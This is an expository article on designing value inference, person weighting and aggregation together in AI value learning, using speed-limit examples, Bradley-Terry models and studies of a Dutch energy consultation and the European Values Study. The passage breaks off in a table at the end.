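# Joint design of value inference, weighting and aggregation in value learning

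## The three steps and the question of designing them together

Value learning research studies how an AI system can work out what people care about from evidence such as their choices, ratings or words, so that programmers need not write down every goal in advance. Most of this work has concerned one system and one person. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers from up to November 2023 and found that most looked only at alignment between two agents. They were surprised by how few tried to combine several people's utility functions (numerical scores of how good each outcome is for a person), even though researchers often use such functions to represent values.

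A recommender system or chatbot serves many people who disagree with one another. Its designers have to estimate what each person values, decide how much each person counts, and combine the results into something the system can act on. Research groups have mostly worked on these steps separately. Whether the steps should be designed together is an open question.

### From data to decision

The whole process is a chain:

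person *i*'s data → estimate of *i*'s value system → person weights → aggregation rule → decision

The decision is $a^* = F(\hat v_1,\dots,\hat v_n;\,\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n)$, where $\hat v_i$ is the estimate of person *i*'s value system, $\alpha_i$ is that person's weight in the group, and $F$ is the aggregation rule that combines the estimates into one result.

A value is a consideration, such as safety or freedom, by which a person judges options. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) represents a person's value system as a table of judgements and a list of value weights. The table records how well the person thinks each option does on each value. The weights add up to 1 and record how much each value matters to the person relative to the others. In the paper's example, a group of friends chooses between a private car and car sharing,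 scoring each option from 1 to 7 on each value. The second friend gives the private car a 6 for power, because he can go where he likes, but only a 3 for tradition and a 3 for safety, because he thinks he drives badly. He gives car sharing a 2 for power, a 5 for tradition and a 5 for safety. His value weights are 0.2 for power, 0.2 for tradition and 0.6 for safety.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) turn these numbers into a preference by multiplying each judgement by its value weight and adding the results. They call the judgements a "grounding", while other authors use "interpretation". For the second friend, the total is 3.6 for the private car and 4.4 for car sharing, so he would rather share.

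Person weights set how much each person counts in the group result, and nothing in one person's value system determines them. A two-person case shows why it matters to keep them separate from value weights. Ana and Ben must agree on a speed limit for their street. They make the same judgements and differ only in their value weights.

| | Strict limit | Loose limit |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement on safety | 8 | 3 |
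| Judgement on freedom | 2 | 6 |
| Ana's utility (safety 0.8, freedom 0.2) | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Ben's utility (safety 0.2, freedom 0.8) | 3.2 | 5.4 |

If Ana and Ben each count for half, the averages are 5.0 and 4.5 and the strict limit wins. If Ben counts for 0.7, perhaps because he lives on the street and Ana only drives through it, the averages become 4.28 and 4.86 and the loose limit wins. The loose limit also wins if both count equally and Ana's weight on safety is 0.6 instead of 0.8 (4.4 against 4.8). Someone who saw only the group result could not tell which weight had changed, although the two cases call for different responses. Asking Ana more questions can correct a wrong estimate of her value weight, which is a fact about her, but data on Ben's preferences cannot settle his person weight, because that is a decision about who has what standing.

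*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) separates feature weights from person weights in its notation, giving each type of voter a vector of weights on the features of the options and a share of the population. The paper also shows that a person weight can be a poor guide to a person's real influence. If two groups have exactly opposite vectors, the weighted average points the same way as the larger group's vector, whether that group makes up 51 or 99 per cent of the population.

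### Three steps, or five

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual division of this work in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*. They split what they call value inference into identification (which values are relevant in a context), estimation (how each person prioritises them) and aggregation (the society's consensus). Context enters at the first step because it changes which values are relevant and how people rank them. For example, someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic.

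Liscio and colleagues claim that this modular layout separates distinct research problems, and that mapping the dependencies between the processes reveals problems that would otherwise be missed. For example, identification influences both estimation and aggregation, and they describe these connections as "largely unexplored". They also want participants to be able to send the process back to an earlier step.

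The two advantages are somewhat in tension. Dividing up the research is convenient for researchers, but modules that pass their own tests may not produce a good decision when connected, because the steps depend on one another. Suppose the identification step leaves cost off the list for Ana and Ben's street, and Ben opposes the strict limit mainly because the speed bumps are expensive. An estimator that includes only safety and freedom will attribute his choices to a strong attachment to freedom. The aggregation rule then gives weight to a preference he does not have, even if its own arithmetic is correct.

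Authors disagree about where one step ends and the next begins. Liscio and colleagues define estimation in terms of how people prioritise values, while Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, restating the same framework, also include people's interpretations of the values in that step. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the framework leaves out how a system learns what a value means for concrete decisions. They use the term "value learning" only for that task, which is narrower than its usual meaning.

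An older plan, *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2020, revised from a 2018 draft), argues more openly for division. It breaks alignment into five jobs and gives each to an imaginary character. Erin collects data, Dave infers the likely states of the world, Charlie works out how desirable those states are, Bob designs rewards, and Alice acts on them. Hoang hopes that the subproblems are "sufficiently orthogonal" for researchers to solve them independently and then combine the solutions. This is a working assumption, and Hoang calls much of the proposal speculative. He also grants that merging Charlie's and Dave's jobs may be much more computationally efficient.

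This supports separate design less than it seems to, because the merger Hoang has in mind joins a model of the world to a model of what is desirable. Charlie already handles both learning individual preferences and combining them, so the roadmap mostly does not address whether those two tasks are independent. Two of Hoang's other remarks are more relevant. He points out that the weakest component often limits a system's robustness, so designers have to consider the system as a whole. He also wants Charlie to pass on a distribution of likely scores rather than a single number, so that the uncertainty is preserved.

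### The Bradley-Terry model

Much of the evidence about people's values consists of comparisons, in which a person picks one of two options. The standard way to turn comparisons into utilities is the Bradley-Terry model. It treats choice as noisy and makes the probability of preferring option *a* to option *b* depend only on the difference between their utilities:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(a)-u(b))}}$$

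Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Ana's utilities differ by 3.2, so the model predicts she would choose the strict limit about 96 times in 100. Ben's differ by 2.2 in the other direction, so he would choose the loose limit about 90 times in 100. Researchers observe the choices and look for the utilities that make those choices most probable. In practice, they minimise the sum of $\log(1+e^{-(u(\text{chosen})-u(\text{rejected}))})$ over all the comparisons. Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on differences between utilities.

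The formula applies equally well to one person's comparisons and to a crowd's, but applying it to a crowd's can combine people's preferences as well as estimate them. Developers of language models commonly pool the comparisons of many annotators and fit one reward model, a learned function that scores the system's outputs. They then train the system to produce outputs with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when annotators really do disagree, this fit is more than statistical estimation, because it merges their conflicting judgements into one collective preference. If Ana and Ben supply equally many comparisons of the two speed limits, a pooled fit returns a difference of about 0.12 in favour of the strict limit. A reader would take that number to mean that a typical person is nearly indifferent, although neither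 Ana nor Ben is close to indifferent.

Training after the fit also matters, because it can turn an error that looks minor when developers test the reward model into a large one in the finished system's behaviour. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues set out, this training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{\beta d}$, where *d* is the difference in reward and $\beta$ measures how strongly the training favours high scores. An erroneous difference of 0.1 raises the odds by about 11 per cent when $\beta$ is 1, but multiplies them by more than seven when $\beta$ is 20.

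### What utilitarian and egalitarian rules aim at

A utilitarian rule chooses the option with the largest weighted sum of utilities, $\sum_i \alpha_i u_i(a)$. An egalitarian rule chooses the option whose worst-off person does best, $\max_a \min_i u_i(a)$. Ana and Ben's utilities add up to 10.0 under the strict limit and 9.0 under the loose one, so with equal person weights the utilitarian rule selects the strict limit. The egalitarian rule selects the loose limit because the less satisfied person gets 3.6 under it, compared with 3.2 under the strict one.

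The estimates are identical in both cases. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) makes the same point about group recommendations. Even when two users rate every option in full, two established rules can pick different options from the same ratings, so better estimation cannot settle the joint choice. McKinlay and colleagues therefore describe aggregation as a value-laden process in its own right, in which different methods may benefit different people.

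Research on value systems uses "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" in a slightly different sense, and the difference can reverse a decision. There the rule looks for a single consensus value system to represent the group and measures how far each person is from it. Liscio and colleagues describe the utilitarian consensus as the one closest to the majority and the egalitarian consensus as the one that minimises the distance to the most displaced individual. *Aggregating Value Systems for Decision Support* (Lera Leri et al., 2024) offers a method that covers the range between the two. If Cleo, whose weight on safety is 0.3, joins Ana (0.8) and Ben (0.2), the safety weight with the smallest total distance to all three is the middle one, 0.3, while the one with the smallest maximum distance is 0.5, halfway between the extremes. Scoring the speed limits with the egalitarian weight of 0.5 gives 5.0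 for the strict limit and 4.5 for the loose one. Applying the egalitarian rule to the three people's utilities instead favours the loose limit, 3.6 to 3.2, so someone who asks for an "egalitarian" system has to say what it should equalise.

### Separate design, joint design and joint fitting

In separate design, a team chooses and tests each step on its own, and each step passes on only its final output. For Ana, that output might be the single number 0.8, her weight on safety. The team responsible for estimation will probably judge its work by the average size of its errors, and by that measure estimates of 0.65 and 0.95 are equally bad. Their effect on the group's decision depends on the aggregation rule. With Ben's values and the judgements held fixed, the utilitarian rule selects the strict limit as long as Ana's estimated weight is above about 0.69, so only the estimate of 0.65 reverses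 the decision. The egalitarian rule selects the loose limit up to about 0.93, so only the estimate of 0.95 reverses the decision. The estimation team therefore needs to know the rule to tell which error to guard against.

Joint design means choosing the steps with regard to one another, though they may well remain separate modules. One way to do this is to pass on more than a point estimate. If the evidence fits weights of 0.6 and 1.0 for Ana equally well, the average is 0.8, but the utilitarian decision is the loose limit under one weight and the strict limit under the other. A rule that receives only the average cannot detect this. A designer can also send corrections back to earlier steps, so that the estimation step next asks Ana a question near the threshold of 0.69, where her answer could change the result, and stops asking about matters that could not. In the neighbouring field of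 training data for language models, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly keeps the generation of responses, their evaluation and their conversion into training signals as distinct stages, but recommends designing them jointly.

Joint fitting goes further by estimating individual and group quantities in one optimisation. The 2025 method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues jointly learns a shared meaning for each value, several sets of value weights, and the assignment of each person to one of those sets. There is no separate aggregation step that takes finished individual estimates as input. Instead, the method keeps adjusting the parts to each other, because a change in the shared meanings alters the weights that best explain each person's choices, and vice versa.

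Real systems often mix these forms. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a pipeline that fits shared reward functions and each annotator's weights on them in one step, then handles democratic filtering and jury selection in separate stages. Baharav and colleagues sort existing practice by the information available at the aggregation step. Some developers pool everyone's raw data and fit one model, some learn a model of each person and let the models vote, and some merge the individual models directly. Each approach uses richer information about individuals than the one before. Baharav and colleagues study the last as a best case, because if good aggregation is impossible even when the individual models are known, a pipeline with less information cannot be expected to achieve it. Pooling also shows that merging steps is not enough for joint design, since a developer can pool data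 without considering the aggregation rule.

This suggests testing joint design by running the process twice with the same people, data and stated aim for the group, once with steps that the designers built and tuned separately and once with steps they chose together. If the estimates become more accurate but the decision stays the same, that does not count in favour of joint design, though the accuracy may be useful for other reasons. If the decisions differ, the better one is the one that the stated aim would select if everyone's value system were known exactly. Researchers can check this in a simulation but can only approximate it with real people. The question is then when building the steps separately changes the group's decision.

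## Estimating value systems and then combining them

Researchers estimated the value systems of participants in a Dutch energy consultation in one project and combined them in another, so the two steps were designed separately. In April and May 2020, 1,376 people took part in the consultation, which concerned the future energy policy of Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the north of the country. Each participant divided 100 points among six options and could then explain in writing why an option deserved its points. On average, people gave 29 points to the municipality taking the lead, 22 to residents acting for themselves, 15 to large-scale generation at a few sites, 13 to energy storage, 9 to leaving the matter to the market, and 5 to becoming a major energy supplier.

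### Ranking values from points and reasons

The points show what people want but not why they want it. Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, tried to recover the reasons. They estimated a ranking of values for each person instead of numerical value weights. Four annotators had found 18 values in the written motivations, and the researchers kept the five that came up at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

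A table of zeros and ones connects the values to the options. A cell contains 1 if the value is relevant to the option and 0 if it is not, so the table is a coarse version of a person's judgements. Everyone starts with the same table, which has a 1 wherever at least 20 motivations from the whole group link the value to the option. The score of value *v* for person *i* is then the number of points that the person gave to options for which the value is relevant:

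$$s_i(v)=\sum_o T_i(v,o)\,c_i(o)$$

Here $T_i(v,o)$ is the cell in the person's table and $c_i(o)$ is the number of points for option *o*. Suppose someone gives 30 points to municipal leadership, 40 to residents' own projects, 10 to the market and 20 to large-scale generation. Cost-effectiveness scores 100, nature 90, leadership and cooperation 80 each, and self-determination 70.

The common starting table causes a problem here. It marks cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six options, so this value scores 100 for every participant and always comes first or joint first, however people divide their points. The table pools everyone's motivations, so some aggregation has already taken place before individual value systems are estimated.

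### When choices and reasons conflict

To correct the table for each person, Siebert and colleagues rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something means treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. Values that shaped a person's choice should appear in their explanation of it, so the researchers give written reasons priority over points when the two conflict.

The smallest correction breaks ties. If the person in the example mentions cooperation but not leadership, cooperation moves ahead of leadership. A larger correction applies when someone justifies an option by a value that ranks low on points. Suppose the same person writes only one motivation, giving self-determination as the reason for the 40 points for residents' own projects. That value ranks last on points, so the method changes the cells of the other four values to 0 for this option. Each loses 40 points,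 leaving cost-effectiveness with 60, nature with 50, and leadership and cooperation with 40 each. Self-determination keeps its 70 and moves from last place to first.

Reasons for different options can also conflict. If the person explains the municipal option by leadership and the residents' option by self-determination, each explanation seems to imply a different top value. The method then treats each value as irrelevant to the option the person explained by the other value, which lowers leadership from 80 to 40 and self-determination from 70 to 40. The researchers' combined method makes this correction first, then corrects conflicts between reasons and points, and finally breaks any ties.

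All of this assumes that a value is irrelevant to a person who doesn't mention it. A resident who thinks it obvious that money should be well spent may not write it down, and the correction will then lower the score for cost-effectiveness. The aggregation step receives only the finished ranking and table, so it cannot distinguish a value that a person rejected from one they forgot to mention.

### How well the estimates match human readers

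*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) extended the work and reported its evaluation again. Two evaluators who knew the consultation, but not how the methods worked, read participants' points and motivations and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. They made 1,047 comparisons, of which 766 remained after the researchers removed the answers "I do not know". Both evaluators judged the same pair in 269 cases and agreed in only 122 (45 per cent). Their kappa score, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.247.

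On the 122 agreed pairs, the combined method's overlap with the evaluators was 2.64 times that of the method using points alone. The ratio in the 2022 paper was 3.31. The starting tables in the two papers also differ in one cell. Cooperation is marked as relevant to large-scale generation in the earlier table, although the link appeared in only 17 motivations and the threshold was 20. The later table has a 0 in that cell. It is hard to tell how much this difference affected the results, but the combined method's average ranking also changed. Self-determination rose from fifth in 2022 to third in 2024, though it was not significantly ahead of leadership in the later ranking.

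These ratios probably overstate how well the method recovers people's values. The evaluators read the motivations, which favors a method that prioritizes motivations. Counting the values in the motivations and ignoring the points did almost as well as the combined method. The researchers also drew the test pairs from cases where their methods disagreed, so the result does not describe a typical pair. Liscio and colleagues did not ask the participants whether the rankings were right, which they acknowledge would be the most effective check.

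They did simulate going back to participants. A language model predicted which values each motivation expressed, and the system selected the people whose points and motivations produced the most different rankings. It then retrieved the correct labels for those people's motivations and retrained the model. Each round added 39 people, 5 per cent of those available. Selecting people this way did no better than picking them at random or picking the motivations about which the model was least certain. It tended to select people who had written very little, because a ranking based on one or two motivations consists mostly of ties and so differs greatly from a ranking based on points.

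The negative result is relevant to joint design, which also involves choosing questions based on their use in later steps. Liscio and colleagues chose people based on how inconsistent their individual estimates were, rather than whether an answer could change the group's result. A person can be very inconsistent about two values that don't affect the decision. The experiment leaves open whether choosing people based on their possible effect on the group's result would work better.

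### Combining 795 value systems

Lera Leri et al. took 795 of the estimated value systems and looked for the consensus with the smallest overall distance from them. In the notation used so far, the distance is

$$U_p(x)=\left[\sum_i \alpha_i\sum_j |x_{ij}-x_j|^p\right]^{1/p}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person *i*'s number for item *j*, $x_j$ is the consensus number, and $\alpha_i$ is that person's weight. An item may be a value's position in a ranking or one cell of a judgement table. The parameter *p* sets how much more a large disagreement counts than a small one. At *p* = 1 the result is the utilitarian consensus, the weighted median on each item. At *p* = 2 it is the weighted mean. As *p* goes to infinity, the result approaches the egalitarian consensus, halfway between the lowest and highest numbers. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, *p* = 2 gives a safety weight of 0.43, between the utilitarian 0.3 and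 the egalitarian 0.5.

The method solves this problem twice, once for the judgement tables and once for the value rankings, and neither solution depends on the other. (Averaging the two parts separately can produce a group decision that contradicts the individual ones.) In the Dutch case, everyone had the same person weight. The consensus positions of the five values, where 1 is the top of the ranking, were:

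| *p* | Cost-effectiveness | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The egalitarian consensus ranks all five values equally, so it gives the municipality no order of priority. With 795 people, someone is likely to put each value first and someone else to put it last, and the midpoint between first and fifth is third. The largest distance between any person and the consensus falls from 3 positions to 2, while the average distance rises by at most 8 per cent.

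The judgement tables were even less informative. At *p* = 1, every cell of the consensus table is 0, because no link between a value and an option appears in more than half of the individual tables; the most common link, between leadership and the municipal option, appears in 45.2 per cent. At *p* = ∞, every cell is 0.5, because for each link at least one person has a 1 and another has a 0. If the municipality multiplied either table by value weights to score the options, all six would tie whatever the weights were, even though participants gave the most popular option about six times as many points as the least popular. Only the table at *p* = 2, which records the share of people who made each link, could be used to rank the options.

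The zeros seem to come from how the estimation step treats values that a person did not mention. The shares in the *p* = 2 table add up to about 2.8 links per person, whereas Liscio and colleagues report that their combined method leaves an average of 15.7 links in each person's 30-cell table. The tables that Lera Leri et al. combined therefore appear to contain little more than the values people mentioned, while the tables in the 2024 paper keep most of the common starting table. With an average of 15.7 links, at least one cell must have a 1 for more than half of the people, so the utilitarian consensus could not consist entirely of zeros. The treatment of unmentioned values therefore determines whether the utilitarian rule returns a usable table, and testing the estimation and combination steps separately would not show this.

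### The European Values Study

Lera Leri et al. also applied the method to 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes across Europe. They treated each country as one individual with two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and examined two actions, parenthood by homosexual couples and divorce. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of its respondents who consider religion important, which ranges from 0.22 in the Czech Republic to 0.94 in Georgia. The researchers used religious respondents' answers about the two actions to estimate the judgements under religiosity, and other respondents' answers to estimate the judgements under permissiveness.

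The researchers present this as a simplified illustration, and the estimation step mixes two kinds of quantity. Germany's figure of 0.36 means that 36 per cent of respondents consider religion important, not that a typical German gives religiosity a value weight of 0.36. The estimation step has therefore already combined individuals within each country, weighting each person equally, before the aggregation rule combines the countries.

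The researchers then ran the aggregation twice, once weighting countries equally and once weighting them by population. A figure above 0.5 in the religiosity columns means that the consensus puts religiosity above permissiveness. The last two columns give the consensus judgement of homosexual parenthood from the standpoint of religiosity, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| *p* | Religiosity, equal weights | Religiosity, by population | Judgement, equal weights | Judgement, by population |
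|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | −0.288 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | −0.224 | −0.128 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | −0.200 | −0.154 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.148 | −0.148 |

Under the utilitarian rule, the choice of weights reverses the order of the two values and moves the judgement from clearly negative to about zero. At *p* = 3, religiosity ranks first under both sets of weights, and in the egalitarian case the results are identical. The egalitarian figure of 0.580 is the midpoint between the Czech Republic and Georgia, so Germany's population does not affect it.

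The same *p* can also have different effects in the two optimisations. Lera Leri et al. found that the consensus becomes practically the egalitarian one beyond *p* = 13 for the Dutch rankings and 15 for the Dutch judgement tables, but beyond only 6 and 7 for the corresponding European data. They advise decision-makers to plot both optimisations before choosing *p*, since the same setting can be closer to utilitarian for the value preferences and closer to egalitarian for the judgements. This adds a small element of joint design to an otherwise sequential method, because decision-makers take the estimated data into account when they choose the aggregation rule.

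### Why the egalitarian rule cancels person weights

The person weights drop out for a mathematical reason. Take a single item, let $d_i$ be person *i*'s distance from the consensus, and let *D* be the largest of these distances, which belongs to person *k*. As long as $\alpha_k$ is above zero,

$$\alpha_k^{1/p}\,D \;\le\; \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i d_i^p\Big)^{1/p} \;\le\; \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\Big)^{1/p} D$$

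The left side is at most the middle because it keeps only person *k*'s term, and the right side is at least the middle because it replaces every distance with the largest one. Any positive number raised to the power 1/*p* approaches 1 as *p* grows, so both sides approach *D*, and so must the middle. A weight of 0.01 multiplies a person's distance by 0.01 at *p* = 1, by 0.1 at *p* = 2 and by 0.63 at *p* = 10. In the limit, a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 0.99, although a weight of zero still excludes the person.

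The effect can reverse a decision well before the limit. Suppose Ben counts for 0.7 and Ana for 0.3. Setting the derivative of the distance to zero gives the consensus weight *x* on safety:

$$\frac{0.8-x}{x-0.2}=\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/(p-1)}$$

This gives a group weight on safety of 0.380 at *p* = 2, 0.437 at *p* = 3 and 0.458 at *p* = 4, approaching 0.5 as *p* grows. Given Ana and Ben's shared judgements, the strict speed limit wins whenever this weight is above 0.444. Ben's extra standing therefore leads to the loose limit at *p* = 3 but not at *p* = 4, where the strict limit wins, as it would if he and Ana counted equally. If a town debated how much residents should count compared with drivers, a technician's choice of *p* could make its decision irrelevant.

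A designer who wants an egalitarian rule that respects person weights can multiply each person's distance by their weight before taking the maximum. For Ana and Ben, this gives 0.380 and the loose limit. Whether this is right is an ethical question, because one reason to protect the worst-off person is that their protection should not depend on their standing. Either way, whoever sets the person weights has to know the aggregation rule.

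The interaction also affects a proposal for correcting low turnout. In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) note that wealthier people are more likely to vote in participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. They suggest that an intermediate *p* can partly boost the under-represented value systems of people on low incomes. But raising *p* gives more influence to people whose values are far from the consensus, whatever their income. It can therefore benefit a wealthy resident with extreme values a good deal while doing nothing for a low-income resident with average ones. Anyone who falsely reported an extreme value would also gain influence. Higher person weights for low-income residents would address the problem directly, but a higher *p* reduces the effect of those weights.

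### Shared or personal judgements

A designer also has to decide whether people share the same judgements and differ only in their value weights, or whether each person has their own judgements. Abia Alonso and colleagues call these universal and personal judgements. The choice affects how much has to be estimated. With five values and six options, universal judgements require one table of 30 cells for the whole group, while personal judgements for 795 people require 23,850 cells, plus each person's ranking of the values.

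It also affects whether people's value weights are comparable. Abia Alonso and colleagues use gun control as an example. Some people associate security with strict gun control, and others with being able to defend themselves with a gun. Suppose two people both rank security as their most important value, but one gives carrying a gun a judgement of +1 on security and the other gives it −1. A method that averages weights and judgements separately returns a consensus in which security comes first and carrying a gun scores 0 on it. Neither person agrees with that score, although both agree with the ranking. Even their agreement on the ranking is partly verbal, because they mean different things by "security".

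Abia Alonso and colleagues therefore recommend personal judgements where people's interpretations differ only slightly. They recommend shared judgements where there is little room for interpretation, as with security in traffic, and where views are so opposed that people would first have to agree on a definition. The advice for opposed views is harder to follow. If the designers impose a definition of security, one side's views disappear from the data before aggregation. If people have to agree on a definition themselves, they must resolve much of the political conflict before the method can start.

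Their more practical proposal is to split "security" into "personal security" and "public security". Suppose both people accept that carrying a gun scores +1 on personal security and −1 on public security. The supporter of gun ownership gives the two values weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for a total of 0.6. The supporter of gun control reverses the weights, for a total of −0.6. They still disagree about guns, but now because of their value weights, which an estimator can compare because each value means the same thing to both people.

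The split moves work from estimation to identification, the step that lists the relevant values. Someone has to notice the two meanings in time to list both, and everyone then has more values to rank. The split also assumes that the two sides agree about the facts. A person who believes that widespread gun ownership makes the public safer would reject the −1, and splitting security into two values would not resolve that disagreement. Still, the proposal is a clear case for sending information from aggregation back to identification, because the confusion causes problems during aggregation but designers can fix it by changing the list of values.

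*Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, describes two other solutions. One is to measure how much people's judgements on a value vary and leave the value out of the consensus if they vary too much. This avoids a meaningless average, but it could exclude the value of security from a debate about guns. The other is to return several consensus value systems, one for each cluster of people with similar interpretations. These can also be learned directly from people's choices.

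### Choosing a consensus by the decisions it leads to

A consensus can be close to everyone's value system on paper and still lead to decisions that few people would make. To prevent this, Abia Alonso and colleagues propose a criterion called minimal decision divergence. It keeps the distance formula but measures the distance between two value systems by how much the resulting decisions differ:

$$v^*=\arg\min_{v}\Big(\sum_i \delta(v,v_i)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

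Here $v_i$ is person *i*'s value system and $\delta$ is the difference between the decisions that two value systems lead to. In a participatory budget, each resident's value system would lead to a set of funded projects, and the method would look for the consensus whose set is most similar to the residents' sets. Abia and colleagues leave open how to measure the difference. The measure could compare pairs of options, complete rankings of them, or numerical utilities.

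Ana, Ben and Cleo's case shows how much the choice of measure matters. Their egalitarian consensus weight on safety was 0.5, which leads to the strict limit, although Ben and Cleo's own value systems both favour the loose one. Let $\delta$ be 1 when two value systems choose different limits and 0 when they choose the same one. With *p* = 1, any consensus weight below 0.444 contradicts only Ana, while any weight above it contradicts both Ben and Cleo, so the criterion selects the loose limit. For a single decision between two options, this is a majority vote among the three value systems. All weights below 0.444 do equally well, so the criterion doesn't identify a single consensus value system. With *p* = ∞, all weights tie, because each contradicts someone.

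If $\delta$ compares utilities instead, the criterion gives the same result as the ordinary method here. The strict limit's advantage over the loose one is 9*x* − 4 when the weight on safety is *x*, so the advantages under two value systems differ by nine times the difference between their weights. Minimising the differences in advantage therefore also minimises the differences in weight, and the egalitarian consensus is again 0.5. The criterion can thus become a vote or the ordinary method, depending on how the designer measures the difference between decisions.

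Computation is another obstacle. The amount required grows with the number of options. When there are too many, Abia and colleagues suggest using a sample, which only approximates the criterion. In 2025 they knew of no method that implemented the criterion and had no evidence that one would be fast enough to use.

In an implementation presented in 2026, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues form groups whose members can agree on a value system, rather than seeking a single consensus for everyone. Each person has bounds around their own value system, and a group's value system must lie within the bounds of all its members. According to the paper, this keeps the group's decisions as close as possible to those of its members and avoids forcing people into an agreement they do not want.

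Bounds of this kind limit how far the weights can move, but a small move can still change a decision. On Ana and Ben's street, a person whose weight on safety is 0.5 prefers the strict limit. If that person's bounds run from 0.4 to 0.6, a group weight of 0.42 lies within them and still leads to the loose limit. Ana's weight, by contrast, could fall from 0.8 to 0.45 without changing her choice. To protect decisions, the bounds would have to be narrow for people close to the threshold but could be wide for everyone else. Setting them that way requires knowing the options before estimating the value systems.

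## What choices do not reveal, and why it matters for a group

Even unlimited data about people's choices would not settle some facts about their values, because different value systems can lead to the same choices. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Ben's choices between two speed limits identify which limit he prefers, but they do not identify other quantities, however often he chooses. Some of these gaps are harmless while a system serves only Ben, since every value system that fits his choices recommends the same limit. They matter when a rule adds his numbers to Ana's or compares them with hers.

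### The scale of utility

The Bradley-Terry model as given earlier treats everyone as equally consistent. In practice some people choose their preferred option almost every time while others waver. A more general version gives each person a decisiveness $b_i$:

$$P_i(X \succ Y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b_i\,(u_i(X)-u_i(Y))}}$$

Only the product of decisiveness and the difference in utility affects the choices, so only the product is identifiable. A person with a mild preference who answers carefully is indistinguishable from a person with a strong preference who answers carelessly. Take two people who disagree about options X and Y:

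| | Decisiveness | True difference, X minus Y | Chance of choosing X | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 2 | +0.5 | 73% | +1.0 |
| Person B | 0.5 | −1.2 | 35% | −0.6 |
| Sum | | −0.7 | | +0.4 |

A system serving only A would correctly pick X, and one serving only B would correctly pick Y. For the two together, the estimates favour X and the true differences favour Y. More comparisons would not help, because they would only bring the estimates closer to +1.0 and −0.6. (Pooling equal numbers of both people's comparisons in one reward model also favours X, by 0.17.)

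In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) mention the ambiguity of scale only briefly and call it "unproblematic", since multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a positive number leaves the agent's ranking of outcomes unchanged. That is right for one agent, but in a group the estimated sum is $\sum_i b_i\,(u_i(X)-u_i(Y))$, so each person's decisiveness, $b_i$, acts as a weight that nobody chose. Here A counts four times as much as B, and X wins whenever A is more than 2.4 times as decisive as B. Even if the designers had deliberately given B twice A's weight, A would still count twice as much as B. People who have time to read each question, or who are answering in their first language, will probably be more consistent than others, and a utilitarian sum would give their preferences more weight as a result.

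Comparisons also do not determine the zero point of each person's utility. This makes no difference to a utilitarian rule, because adding 4 to all of Ben's utilities adds 4 to the total for every option. But it can change which option an egalitarian rule chooses. Ben's utilities were 3.2 under the strict limit and 5.4 under the loose one. The loose limit won because its worst-off person, Ana, had 3.6, which is more than Ben's 3.2 under the strict limit. With 4 added, Ben has 7.2 and 9.4. Ana is now the worst-off person under both limits, and she has 6.8 under the strict one, so the strict limit wins. Ben's choices fit both sets of numbers equally well. An egalitarian designer therefore has to find a common zero as well as the common unit that a utilitarian designer needs.

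All this assumes that there are true differences between people to find. Hoang asks whether a score of 5 from John means the same as a score of 5 from Jane, and points out that in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory a person's utilities are fixed only up to a positive multiple and an added constant. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, note that economists and moral philosophers have long doubted such comparisons because there is no universal scale. Someone who rejects these comparisons entirely would say that the estimated sum of +0.4 isn't wrong, because there is no true sum to compare it with. But they would have no reason to accept it either, since it still depends on how consistently A and B answered.

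### Value weights and judgements

Choices also do not reveal a person's value weights separately from their judgements. A weight of 0.8 with a judgement of 0.5 contributes 0.4 to the person's utility, as does a weight of 0.4 with a judgement of 1.0.

Requiring the weights to add up to 1 does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose Dana chooses between keeping her street as it is and a redesign that would make it safer but restrict parking. These two value systems predict the same choices, where each judgement is the redesign's advantage over the present street:

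| | Safety: weight × judgement | Freedom: weight × judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded Dana | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.2 × (−0.6) | +0.28 |
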